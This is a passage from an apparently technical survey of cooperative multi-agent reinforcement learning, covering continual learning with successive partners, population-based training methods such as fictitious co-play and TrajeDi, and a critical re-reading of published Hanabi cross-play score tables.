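With $g = (1, -2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 1)$, the result is $(1.5, -1.5)$. A small step in this direction leaves the average error on the stored samples unchanged, but the error for one past partner can still rise if it falls for another.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored games. It penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier partners:

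$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_m I_m\,(w_m - w_m^*)^2$$

Here $w_m$ is a weight, $w_m^*$ is its value after the earlier training, $I_m$ is an estimate of its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The offline version keeps a separate penalty for each past partner, while the online version merges them into one.

The table gives final scores on the hard task, without practice games before the test. Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are two rules for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, led to faster adaptation to new partners here.

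| Training | Average, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Average, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| EWC, offline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| EWC, online | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With Adam, plain sequential training ended at an average score of 0.39, or just under 10 points out of 25. The learner had clearly been able to play with its earlier partners. Its five final scores add up to 1.95, and the last partner contributes at most 1, so the first four averaged at least 0.24. Adding the forgetting of 0.60 gives an average best score with those four of at least 0.84, or 21 points.

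Replay with SGD forgot least, but it had also learned less. By the same calculation, its best scores with the first four partners averaged at most about 0.68. With SGD, even training with all the partners at once reached only 0.50, and training with them in sequence with no remedy for forgetting did as well as any of the remedies. Low forgetting is therefore impressive only if the learner had first reached a good score.

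Online EWC with Adam was the best sequential method, at 0.55. A-GEM with Adam did no better than the plain sequence, perhaps because Adam rescales the corrected gradient, which can make the step conflict with the stored samples again. Nekoei and colleagues averaged five runs per method but list no error margins with these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Replay as partial access to past partners

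Nekoei and colleagues list replay under P, but it requires both a series of partners and permission for the developer to keep the games. In their tests with 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 stored samples per partner, storing more gave better final scores with both optimisers.

At the largest size, the stored games approach the amount of data available with simultaneous access. The learner that trained with all five partners at once used a buffer of 163,840 samples, five times the usual 32,768. But stored games only show how a partner responded to the learner's old behaviour, not how it would respond if the learner tried a different hint. This may explain much of the gap between replay with Adam, at 0.44, and simultaneous training, at 0.70.

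Even simultaneous training scored well below the 0.84 that the sequential learner had reached with its early partners. One likely reason is that the same hint can call for different responses with different partners. A network with memory can identify its partner from earlier moves, but at the start of a game there are none.

Weight consolidation did better on a newer benchmark. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) trained independent PPO agents on sequences of Overcooked kitchens, with no access to past kitchens. A score of 1 equals the best one cook could achieve alone. In the easiest kitchens, plain sequential training ended at 0.05, A-GEM at 1.17 and online EWC at 1.61. The best method was PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task.

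PackNet would be harder to use with a sequence of partners than with a sequence of kitchens, because an agent can see which kitchen it is in but has to infer a partner's convention before it can choose the matching weights. Tomilin and colleagues also report that changing partners make cooperative behaviour harder to retain. How forgetting depends on task similarity is still an open question, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lifelong Hanabi offers one way to study this question, since cross-play scores measure how compatible two partners are.

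### Fictitious co-play

A developer who has no partners can train a population of them and then give the learner access to all of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a simple version called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random seeds.
2. Keep three checkpoints of each, meaning saved copies from different stages of training: the untrained network, the version that first reaches about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
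3. Freeze these 96 partners and train a learner with partners drawn at random from the set.

The learner $\pi$ maximises its average score with the $K$ partners:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The seeds produce different conventions, and the checkpoints add different levels of skill without extra training. Training the seeds takes a lot of compute, however. Each agent trained for a billion steps on its own graphics processor, so the partners alone took 32 billion steps. Training took three to eight days, depending on the size of the population.

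Strouse and colleagues tested learners in five Overcooked kitchens. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | With checkpoints | Finished agents only | Finished agents, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Learners trained without the early checkpoints made fewer than half as many deliveries when paired with the model of human players. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks recovered some of the loss. A learner trained only with expert partners has never had to work around a partner who stands still, and the human players in the study rarely moved.

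Weak partners may be less useful in Hanabi, where a bad play can end the game. Cui and colleagues' k-level experiments also suggest this.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the other agents. Participants also preferred it, though only narrowly over an agent trained with a model of human players. The method doesn't train on human data, but the researchers chose the population size by testing learners with a model built from recorded human games. A developer without such recordings would have to choose the size some other way.

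### Adding a reward for diversity

Different seeds don't guarantee useful differences. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore train $n$ partners together with the learner $\pi_L$ and reward the partners for playing differently. Their method, TrajeDi, maximises

$$J(\pi_L, \pi_L) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\pi_L, \pi_i) + J(\pi_i, \pi_i)\right] + \kappa D$$

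where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the diversity term $D$. In its basic form, the term is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i}\left[\log\frac{\pi_i(\tau)}{\bar{\pi}(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_i(\tau)$ is the probability that partner $i$ would choose the actions in game $\tau$, and $\bar{\pi}(\tau)$ is the average of this probability over all partners. With two partners, $D$ is zero if they always play identically and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if they never play the same game, because each game is then twice as likely under the policy that produced it as under the average.

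In the basic form, two partners reach the maximum even if they differ in only one irrelevant move per game. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a setting that makes a single different move count only around the time it happens.

They tested the method in a game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Rows 1 and 2 both earn 1 with column 1. Each of the other eight rows earns 1 with its own column and almost nothing with any other, so column 1 is the only column that earns 1 with two different rows. The diversity term rewards the two partners for using different rows, and the learner's own score rewards them for staying compatible with the learner. In 50 runs, learners trained this way reliably found column 1, or one of its two rows. Without the diversity term, learners did little better than chance with partners from other runs.

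The gain in Hanabi was smaller but clear. In a poster on the method, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report within-method cross-play scores of 23.65 for single Other-Play agents, 23.66 for a learner trained with a pool of them, and 24.09 for a learner trained with a pool and the diversity term. Training with the pool alone made almost no difference, so in this case the variety came from the diversity term. Because the partners used Other-Play, the developer also had to supply the game's symmetries.

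#### Populations with maximum entropy

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward randomness in the population's average policy. In each state $s$, the bonus is

$$\text{Ent}(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)), \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

The computation needed for this bonus grows in proportion to the number of partners, whereas comparing every pair would take computation proportional to the square of that number. But the bonus depends on every partner's action probabilities, so the partners have to train together, unlike in fictitious co-play, where they train separately.

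This bonus equals the partners' average individual entropy plus the amount by which their policies differ. If one partner always goes left and the other always goes right, the bonus is 0.69, but it is also 0.69 for two identical partners that each choose by tossing a coin. Zhao and colleagues want both kinds of variety, but the total doesn't show which one a population has. In one of their kitchens, a strong bonus raised the entropy to 1.791, just below the maximum of 1.792 for six actions, so the average policy was close to random.

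The learner can also neglect difficult partners, because easy ones contribute more to its average score. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners by the learner's score with them and draw the difficult ones more often. With three partners, the simplest version of this method would draw the hardest partner half the time, the next a third of the time and the easiest a sixth of the time.

### Whether the differences matter

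Both diversity terms measure differences in actions, whether or not those differences affect teamwork. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of cooks who take different routes through the kitchen to do the same job. Its method, CoMeDi, looks for new partners that score badly with the existing ones, because low cross-play scores indicate incompatible conventions.

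More diversity can make the learner worse at coordinating. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, produced the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, but learners trained with it coordinated worse with unfamiliar partners. They found that a population was more useful if it helped the learner infer what its partner was trying to do.

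A language model can supply partners whose differences are easy to describe. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) used one to write descriptions of playing styles, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot. The same model turned each description into a program and judged from test games whether the program behaved as described, while a second model suggested improvements to the program. This method doesn't need a training run for each partner, but it does need a written description of the task, a simulator and capable language models.

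The researchers recorded each learner's score with its most difficult test partner. In Overcooked, that score averaged 31.2 for PopGen, 11.2 for CoMeDi, 2.3 for the maximum-entropy method and zero for fictitious co-play. PopGen's score varied greatly across five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The test partners were also programs with distinct playing styles, though written without language models, so they probably resembled PopGen's partners more than they resembled the other methods' partners.

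Varying the task is another option. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this both when it creates the partners and when it trains the learner. According to the paper, an earlier attempt to combine partner and task variety performed poorly with standard networks.

### How many partners are enough

Fictitious co-play averaged 8.4 deliveries with the model of human players when its partner population came from 4 seeds, and 10.6 when it came from 32. Larger populations made little difference, with 10.4 deliveries for 64 seeds and 10.8 for 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might require an unrealistically large population.

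*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five-player Hanabi. With 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, the usual versions of TrajeDi and the maximum-entropy method had room for only one partner, because each partner needs its own store of games. The paper's method, ScaPT, gives all partners one shared network and a small output module each. Without a diversity term, these modules soon chose the same actions.

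To compare population sizes, they also ran the other two methods with a shared network. The table gives average scores with 40 self-play agents from four other training methods:

| Partners in training | TrajeDi | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods improved as the number of partners rose to eight, and did worse with 15. The declines are uncertain because most are about the size of their standard errors. Hui and colleagues suggest that each method has its own best number of partners. But they trained every model for the same number of epochs, so a learner with 15 partners presumably had about half as much practice with each one as a learner with eight. Longer training might remove the decline.

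A single learner may also have trouble using a large population of training partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues studied this in a 16-round signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (February 2026). Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 possible one-to-one codes, so Bob has to work out which one Alice is using. As the number of training partners grew, a single learner playing Bob increasingly settled for one general strategy instead of adapting to each code.

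Ni and colleagues instead group compatible partners and train a specialist for each group. They measure the similarity of pairs A and B by dividing the sum of their two cross-play scores by the sum of their self-play scores. If each self-play score is 200 and each cross-play score is 50, the similarity is 0.25. In a difficult Overcooked kitchen, they varied the population from 5 to 75 partners and tested the agents with 25 other partners. Larger populations helped both the specialists and the single learner, but the specialists gained more.

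This makes simultaneous access more important, because measuring the similarity of 75 partners takes 2,775 pairings. The agent must also use its partner's behaviour during play to choose a specialist. In the main tests, the unfamiliar partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, self-play with randomly altered rewards, so the results are weaker evidence about partners from other sources.

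### Owning copies, playing live and keeping logs

The codes P and UP don't distinguish between different kinds of access to a partner:

| What the developer has | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the partner | Unlimited games in any order, at simulator speed | The copy can become outdated |
| Live games with the partner | Training whenever the partner is available | Speed, cost and the owner's permission |
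| Recorded games only | Training with an imitation of the partner | No replies to moves that nobody tried |

Every method in this section can be used with copies of the partners. Simultaneous training is also possible with live access if all the partners are available in the same period, but each game can go only as fast as its slowest player. At 300 steps per minute, the pace of Strouse and colleagues' human study, one person would have to play for more than six years without a break to provide a billion steps.

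Imitating people takes far less data. Strouse and colleagues built their models of human players from 25 recorded games. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) reports that earlier work used roughly 24,000 recorded steps for one kitchen. The learner can then play as many games as it needs with the model, but it may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

A generative model can produce a range of partners from recordings. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, describe the usual approach. An encoder $q$ turns each recorded game $\tau$ into a short list of numbers $z$ that represents a playing style. A decoder $p$ predicts the partner's actions from $z$ and the partner's history. Together they maximise

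$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the styles close to a simple distribution $p(z)$. After training, the developer can draw new values of $z$ from $p(z)$ to create partners that don't appear in the recordings.

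*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tested this approach with people and found significant gains over training directly with the simulated populations. But the generative model can't add strategies that are missing from its training data. In one experiment, the simulated partners never learned to use tomatoes. The generative model trained on their games didn't either, and the learner trained with that model worked poorly with people.

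The recordings must also include what the partner saw. A Hanabi log from the learner's seat doesn't show the learner's hand, but the partner saw it and chose its moves accordingly. Imitating the partner properly therefore requires a log from the partner's seat or a complete record of the game.

### Partners that change, leave or cannot be copied

Lifelong Hanabi keeps each partner fixed, so any drop in the score with an old partner counts as a failure. Some forgetting is useful when partners change. If a software update reverses the meaning of a partner's hint, training on old games from a replay memory reinforces the wrong response. A developer can delete those games, or drop that partner's penalty in offline EWC. Online EWC merges the penalties, so removing one partner's share is harder.

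Once a partner is no longer available, the learner can't train with it or be tested with it. Nekoei and colleagues could measure forgetting only because they kept all five partners. Without a copy of a past partner, a developer can check how well the learner predicts that partner's recorded moves, but can't measure how many points the two would score together now.

People change while they play and can't be copied, so researchers usually substitute a simulated population, whose range of behavior depends on how the developer created it. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners limits based on human perception and movement. When the test partners were generated differently from the training partners, agents from fictitious co-play and ordinary population-based training did worse, while agents trained with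 the constrained partners did not. The simulated partners behaved somewhat like real players but varied less, and the planned study with people had not yet taken place.

Copying another firm's agent requires that firm's permission. A car maker might refuse to hand over its driving software but still let a competitor's car meet it in a hosted simulator. The competitor could then train with partners one at a time, or with several at once if their firms hosted them during the same period. If the contract forbids keeping records of the games, the competitor can't use replay or A-GEM, but it can still use weight consolidation. If a firm shares only traffic logs, its competitor has to build an imitation from them, which can't show how the real car would respond to a manoeuvre that no driver in the logs attempted.

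## Reading published scores by what each method was given

A developer choosing between a list of symmetries and a set of finished partners would want to know how many points each might add. Two published tables of two-player Hanabi scores can help. Some of their rows differ by a single requirement, so a reader can estimate what that requirement added. Hu and colleagues published one table with Other-Play in 2020, and Nekoei and colleagues published the other with Lifelong Hanabi in 2021. Independent PPO with a higher entropy coefficient has since beaten every score in both tables, averaging 24.45 in within-method cross-play.

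### The two tables

Every row in the 2020 table is a version of SAD, the method with shared greedy actions. AUX is the auxiliary task that uses hidden-state labels, and OP is Other-Play. The last column leaves out the agent that coordinated worst.

| Method (2020) | Self-play | Within-method cross-play | Without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.02 ± 0.39 |
| SAD + OP | 23.93 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 18.28 ± 0.36 |
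| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 ± 0.69 | 21.09 ± 0.18 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.06 | 22.07 ± 0.11 | 22.49 ± 0.18 |

The 2021 table adds between-method scores and the requirement codes: C for centralised training, GA for shared greedy actions, L for hidden-state labels, SYM for known symmetries, P for pretrained partners in sequence, and UP for pretrained partners all at once. The last three rows show independent Q-learners (IQL) that then trained with five partners, in sequence with experience replay (ER) or all at once. Brackets show how much that training changed each score.

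| Method (2021) | Self-play | Within-method | Between-method | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.85 | 7.70 ± 0.69 | 14.60 ± 0.24 | C, GA |
| SAD + AUX | 23.57 | 20.97 ± 0.80 | 18.51 ± 0.23 | C, GA, L |
| SAD + OP | 24.14 | 10.10 ± 0.87 | 16.09 ± 0.25 | C, GA, SYM |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 23.40 | 21.23 ± 0.25 | 17.77 ± 0.23 | C, GA, L, SYM |
| IQL + ER | 20.91 (−2.98) | 15.73 (+7.06) | 16.32 (+8.09) | P |
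| IQL + AUX + ER | 22.34 (−1.46) | 20.90 (−0.15) | 19.17 (+1.33) | L, P |
| IQL, all partners at once | 20.93 (−2.96) | 16.05 (+7.38) | 17.88 (+9.65) | UP |

Self-play scores are almost no help in predicting the scores in the other columns. In 2020, the four methods scored within 0.16 points of each other in self-play but almost 20 points apart in cross-play.

### Switching symmetries and hidden-state labels on and off

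The four SAD rows in each table cover every combination of training with or without the symmetries and with or without the hidden-state labels. All four use centralised training and shared greedy actions, so comparing them can't show how much either of these contributes to the score.

In 2020, symmetries alone added 12.80 points to plain SAD's cross-play score of 2.52, hidden-state labels alone added 15.13, and both together added 19.55. The separate gains can't add in full, because the total would be 30.45 and the maximum score is 25. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores, which is 21.45 points for plain SAD, is a better measure here. Symmetries alone leave 40 per cent of that gap, and hidden-state labels alone leave 30 per cent. If each removed the same share whether or not the other was used, both together would leave 12 per cent, or 2.6 points. The actual gap was 2.0 points,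 so by this measure the two requirements barely interfere with each other.

But much of the extra gain from symmetries depends on one agent. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents per method, which gives 132 pairings when the order of play counts, and each agent takes part in 22 of them. Working backwards from the last column gives an average of only about 0.5 points for the worst SAD + AUX agent when paired with the other eleven, and about the same for the worst SAD + OP agent. The worst agent trained with both symmetries and hidden-state labels still averaged about 20. Without each method's worst agent, adding symmetries to hidden-state labels raises the score by 1.40 points instead of 4.42.

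A developer who plans to train a single agent should count such failures, since that agent's run could fail. But one failure in 12 runs is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1 to nearly 40 per cent, so the 4.42 is a rough estimate.

The printed standard errors don't show this, because they are calculated as if pairings that share an agent were independent. The standard error for SAD + OP is 0.65, yet removing one agent changes the average by 2.96. Forkel and colleagues propose using each agent in only one pairing, so 12 runs would give six independent results. Wolski and colleagues do the same, and add that a few weak runs can otherwise enter too many pairings. But that doesn't bias the average. If three of eight runs are weak, 36 of the 56 ordered pairings include a weak run, and pairing the runs off at random gives the same share on average.

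### The best agent or the average of ten

In the 2021 table, symmetries alone add 2.40 points within the method, compared with 12.80 a year earlier. Much of the difference comes from how Nekoei and colleagues chose the agents. They had ten agents per SAD variant, and the main table reports only the one that scored best with the between-method test partners. Their appendix gives averages over all ten, and a between-method test of the agents Hu and colleagues had released. The table below shows what each requirement added in each version.

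| Agents and test | Symmetries alone | Hidden-state labels alone | Both | Symmetries added to hidden-state labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, within-method | +12.80 | +15.13 | +19.55 | +4.42 |
| 2020, within-method, worst agent removed | +15.26 | +18.07 | +19.47 | +1.40 |
| 2021, within-method, chosen agent | +2.40 | +13.27 | +13.53 | +0.26 |
| 2021, within-method, average | +7.62 | +16.77 | +17.63 | +0.86 |
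| 2021, between-method, chosen agent | +1.49 | +3.91 | +3.17 | −0.74 |
| 2021, between-method, average | +4.39 | +8.61 | +8.68 | +0.07 |
| 2020 agents retested, between-method | +6.04 | +6.14 | +5.99 | −0.15 |

The chosen SAD agent was unusually good, scoring 7.70 with agents from its own method, where the average was 4.38. The chosen SAD + OP agent scored 10.10, below its group's average of 12.00, because an agent that does well with other methods doesn't necessarily do well with its own. Comparing these two agents instead of the group averages shrinks the apparent effect of symmetries from 7.62 points to 2.40.

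In the table, adding symmetries to hidden-state labels seems to lower the score with partners from other methods from 18.51 to 17.77. The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, but it compares two agents that were each the best of ten. The averages are 17.01 without symmetries and 17.08 with them, and the retested 2020 agents score 17.60 and 17.45. So there is no good evidence that adding symmetries to hidden-state labels helps or harms play with partners from other methods.

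Hidden-state labels and symmetries alone each helped in every version. The gain from symmetries alone ranged from 1.49 to 15.26 points, depending on the agents, the partners and how the scores were averaged.

### What five partners were worth

Nekoei and colleagues print the independent learners' final scores and the changes, so subtraction gives the scores before the learners met any partners:

| Learner before training with partners | Self-play | Within-method | Between-method |
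|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.89 | 8.67 | 8.23 |
| IQL + AUX | 23.80 | 21.05 | 17.84 |

The sequential and simultaneous rows give the same starting scores for plain IQL, so both learners evidently began as the same agent.

Before training with any partners, the learner pretrained with hidden-state labels scored 17.84, which was 9.61 points higher than the learner pretrained without them. Training with five partners in sequence raised the other learner's score by 8.09 points, and training with all five at once raised it by 9.65, to 17.88. In this experiment, a prediction task during pretraining raised the score about as much as training with five partners did.

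The two gains overlap heavily. Training with five partners in sequence added only 1.33 points for the agent that had already learned from the true cards. Perhaps both kinds of training mainly taught the learner to rely less on private codes, so the second had little left to correct.

The gains of 8.09 and 9.65 are probably larger than a typical learner's would be. For the plain IQL rows, Nekoei and colleagues deliberately started with the IQL agent that had the lowest cross-play score, which left the most room for improvement. This choice also inflates the 9.61-point lead of the agent with hidden-state labels.

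Simultaneous access seems to beat sequential access by 1.56 points, but the two rows may also differ in optimiser. The best sequential learner in the between-method tests used SGD, and the best simultaneous learner used Adam. With only one starting agent and one set of partners, we also can't tell how large the difference would usually be.

The comparison also lacks a control for extra training. The sequential learner had up to 200 million further steps with each partner, or a billion in all, whereas the SAD agents had no further training after self-play. More self-play would probably not have improved coordination with unfamiliar partners, but training a learner for the same billion steps with a copy of itself would have shown whether it does.

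Training with partners also lowered the plain learner's self-play score by about three points, so a developer whose agents will mostly play with their own copies would do better without it.

### Requirements inherited through pretrained agents

The last three rows of the 2021 table aren't marked as using centralised training, although every agent in them began in self-play. The "independent" learners probably shared network weights too. The 2021 code builds on Hu and Foerster's programs, and Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) state in *Towards Few-shot Coordination* that their IQL agents share weights.

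The learners also relied on VDN and Other-Play through their partners. If inherited requirements count, the rows marked P and UP each gain C and SYM. Neither row gains GA or L, because none of the five partners used them.

If a developer may leave out inherited requirements because the agents already exist, the same rule has to apply to every row. Hu and colleagues released their SAD + AUX + OP agents, and Nekoei and colleagues downloaded and tested them. Anyone else could do the same without supplying symmetries, hidden-state labels or any of the method's other listed requirements. The rule would therefore give SAD + AUX + OP the shortest list of requirements, although it currently has the longest.

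The alternative is to count everything needed to start from scratch in a new game. By that count, a SAD agent needs one training run. The sequential learner needs six, one for itself and five for the partners, before it starts training with them.

### Who counted as a new partner

"Within-method" means something different in the last three rows. The SAD agents played with other agents that had gone through the same training. The continually trained learners played with nine ordinary IQL or IQL + AUX agents that had never trained with the five partners. The 15.73 for IQL + ER therefore measures how well the learner plays with agents of its original kind. To get a true within-method score, we would have to pair learners that had started from different agents and trained with different sequences of partners. Without that test, we don't know whether two of these learners would coordinate well.

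The between-method pool also includes agents similar to those being tested. It has 20 agents, two from each of ten methods, so every SAD variant plays with two agents trained by its own method. Eight of the 20 trained with hidden-state labels, and such agents tend to play well together. If a SAD + AUX agent scored 21 with those eight, its overall average of 17.01 would mean it averaged only about 14.4 with the other twelve.

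Plain SAD agents scored higher on average with the mixed pool (8.40) than with each other (4.38). A between-method score therefore depends on how well the partners play with unfamiliar agents, as well as on the agent being tested.

The continually trained learners had a further advantage because they had trained with partners similar to some of the test agents, while the SAD agents had practised only with themselves. The learners' five partners came from VDN, VDN + OP and IQL + OP, and six of the test agents came from the same three methods. One of those six was a VDN agent with the same network design as a training partner. Nekoei and colleagues did exclude the training partners themselves from the test.

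Scores from the two studies are also hard to compare because their agents were built differently. The 2020 agents came from four network designs, all with the same kind of memory, with three random seeds per design. The 2021 agents came from five designs with two seeds each. Those five designs used two kinds of memory, and three of them had memory layers half the size of those in the other two.

Varying the agents' networks can change a score more than changing the training method. The self-play bot that Hu and colleagues tested with people scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seeds, though it had been picked for its cross-play score. They also trained two populations of four agents each without supplying any symmetries. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, well above the 15.32 for SAD + OP. This doesn't show that populations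 work better than Other-Play because, as Hu and colleagues warn, the settings of the two populations varied much less. They also found that the populations used colour hints in very different ways, and scored well together because they seldom gave any.

### Best runs, scoring rules and unequal training

Selecting the best run also affects older self-play results. Hu and Foerster report both the mean and the best of 13 runs, because competing methods had used population-based training, which amounts to reporting the best run. With five players, SAD's mean score was 22.06 and its best run scored 23.01. With four players, SAD led VDN by 0.24 points when comparing means and by 0.02 when comparing best runs.

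More runs then raise the expected best score, even when the method is the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 13 runs lies on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three only about 0.8. Given the spread of SAD's five-player runs, that difference is roughly 0.7 points.

Scoring rules can matter more. The Other-Play bot's average of 15.75 with people includes points from the 45 per cent of games in which the team lost all three lives. Under a stricter rule that scores those games as zero, its average could not have exceeded 13.75, even with a perfect score in every other game. The self-play bot's average would have fallen from 9.15 to at most 3.75. Comparing either bot's average with a score from the stricter rule therefore requires recalculating one of them so that both follow the same rule.

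Agents in the same table have often had different amounts of training. Hu and Foerster list two earlier agents side by side, with two-player scores of 20.64 and 22.73, but the first had trained on 100 million samples and the second on 20 billion. Hu and colleagues say the faster set-up in the Other-Play study had a "profound effect" on how quickly agents became competitive. They retrained plain SAD on that set-up, so the four rows in their table are comparable with each other but not with the 2019 results.

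Baselines can also be weak because nobody tuned them for the test. Developers who measure only self-play have no reason to raise the entropy coefficient, although it can determine whether independent PPO coordinates with partners it didn't train with. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compares independent PPO with a risk-averse method, SRPO, in two- and four-player Hanabi. Both methods use a coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that worked for Forkel and colleagues with two players, and train for 30 million steps instead of 10 billion. The baseline's score drops drastically in cross-play, and SRPO's drops less. Because both use the same coefficient, the experiment can show that risk aversion helps at that setting, but not that SRPO beats a well-tuned baseline.

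Forkel and colleagues found the best coefficient in one set of runs, then trained new agents with it and reported those agents' scores. This kept lucky runs in the first set from inflating the reported scores. The 2021 study's main table lacks this precaution.

A short list of requirements can also leave out an important difference. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents R3D2, which trains in self-play alone but scores about as well with R3D2 agents from other runs as with its own training partner. R3D2 reads the game as text, while the older agents read a list of numbers. None of the six codes covers how an agent receives its observations, so R3D2 would look like a plain self-play baseline under them.

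### The case for the 2021 table

Nekoei and colleagues were right to print the requirements beside the scores. They held their own learners to the same standard, listing the learners' need for partners in a column headed "Limitations". Their choice of agents also put their own method at a disadvantage, because the main table compares a learner that began as the weakest IQL agent with the best of ten for each SAD variant. Most of the corrections above are possible only because they also published the averages and the retest.

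They argue more broadly that different partners arise naturally, whereas somebody has to work out the symmetries of each new game by hand. A learner can practise with a finished partner without seeing its network or observations. This is an advantage where several developers already have working agents and let others play with them.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the learners coordinate well with unseen agents "without any additional assumptions made by previous works". This is true for shared greedy actions, but it is true for centralised training and symmetries only if the partners' own training doesn't count.

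The claim that practice with varied partners greatly improves a poor coordinator still holds despite these objections, since the choice of test partners cannot easily explain a rise of eight or nine points. The evidence that such practice improves an already good coordinator is weaker. IQL + AUX + ER has the highest between-method score, 19.17, which is 0.66 points above the best SAD + AUX agent, or about twice the standard error. But it started at 17.84, already above the SAD + AUX average of 17.01.

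That starting score also casts doubt on the value of C and GA for playing with strangers. The IQL + AUX agent had neither VDN's joint value nor shared greedy actions, yet it matched the average SAD + AUX agent both within and between methods. This is only one agent, but a better test could use the scores of all 100 agents with one another, which are on the study's code page, Chandar Lab's *Lifelong Hanabi*. Ten agents used plain IQL, ten VDN and ten SAD, and each method also has ten agents with the auxiliary task and ten with Other-Play. Without any new training, comparing IQL with VDN would show what the joint value adds, and comparing VDN with SAD would show what the greedy action adds. Testing the inherited requirements would take new runs in which the learner practises only with partners that used neither VDN nor Other-Play.

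## Choosing test partners, contact and implementations

Every cross-play test assumes something about how the agents came to interact. Coordination is easier for two car makers that have agreed on a training method than for a robot maker whose machines must share a warehouse with whatever machines the owner already has. A method can do well in one of these situations and badly in the other, so a developer needs to know which one a published score applies to.

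### Which strangers the agent meets

Within-method cross-play fits the two car makers. It assumes that everyone agreed on one method beforehand, as Treutlein and colleagues do in their label-free problem. Between-method cross-play needs no such agreement. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, wrote down formulas for both and added a one-sided test. For a method $M$ and two players, the three scores are

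$$\text{Within}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim M,\ \pi_j \sim M}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right]$$

$$\text{Between}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim M,\ \pi_j \sim M'}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right], \qquad M' \in \mathcal{C} \setminus \{M\}$$

$$\text{One-sided}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim M,\ \pi_j \sim M'}\left[J(\pi_i, \pi_j)\right], \qquad M' \in \mathcal{B}$$

Here $\pi_i \sim M$ is an agent from one training run of $M$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of methods in the experiment. $\mathcal{B}$ contains only methods not designed for playing with strangers, in their case IQL, VDN and SAD. The one-sided test addresses the concern that, if much of the pool consists of agents built to play with strangers, those partners' ability to do so accounts for part of the between-method score.

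Any-Play is also the name of a training method. One player, the specialiser, receives a secret number $z$ at the start of each game, and the other, the accommodator, has to work out the number from its partner's moves. Both receive the reward

$$R + \lambda \log q(z \mid o)$$

where $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the accommodator gives to the true number after observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With 16 possible numbers, a blind guess makes the logarithm −2.77 and a certain, correct one makes it 0. The specialiser therefore has a reason to play in a different style for each number, and the accommodator practises with many styles without a population of partners. Only the accommodator takes the tests.

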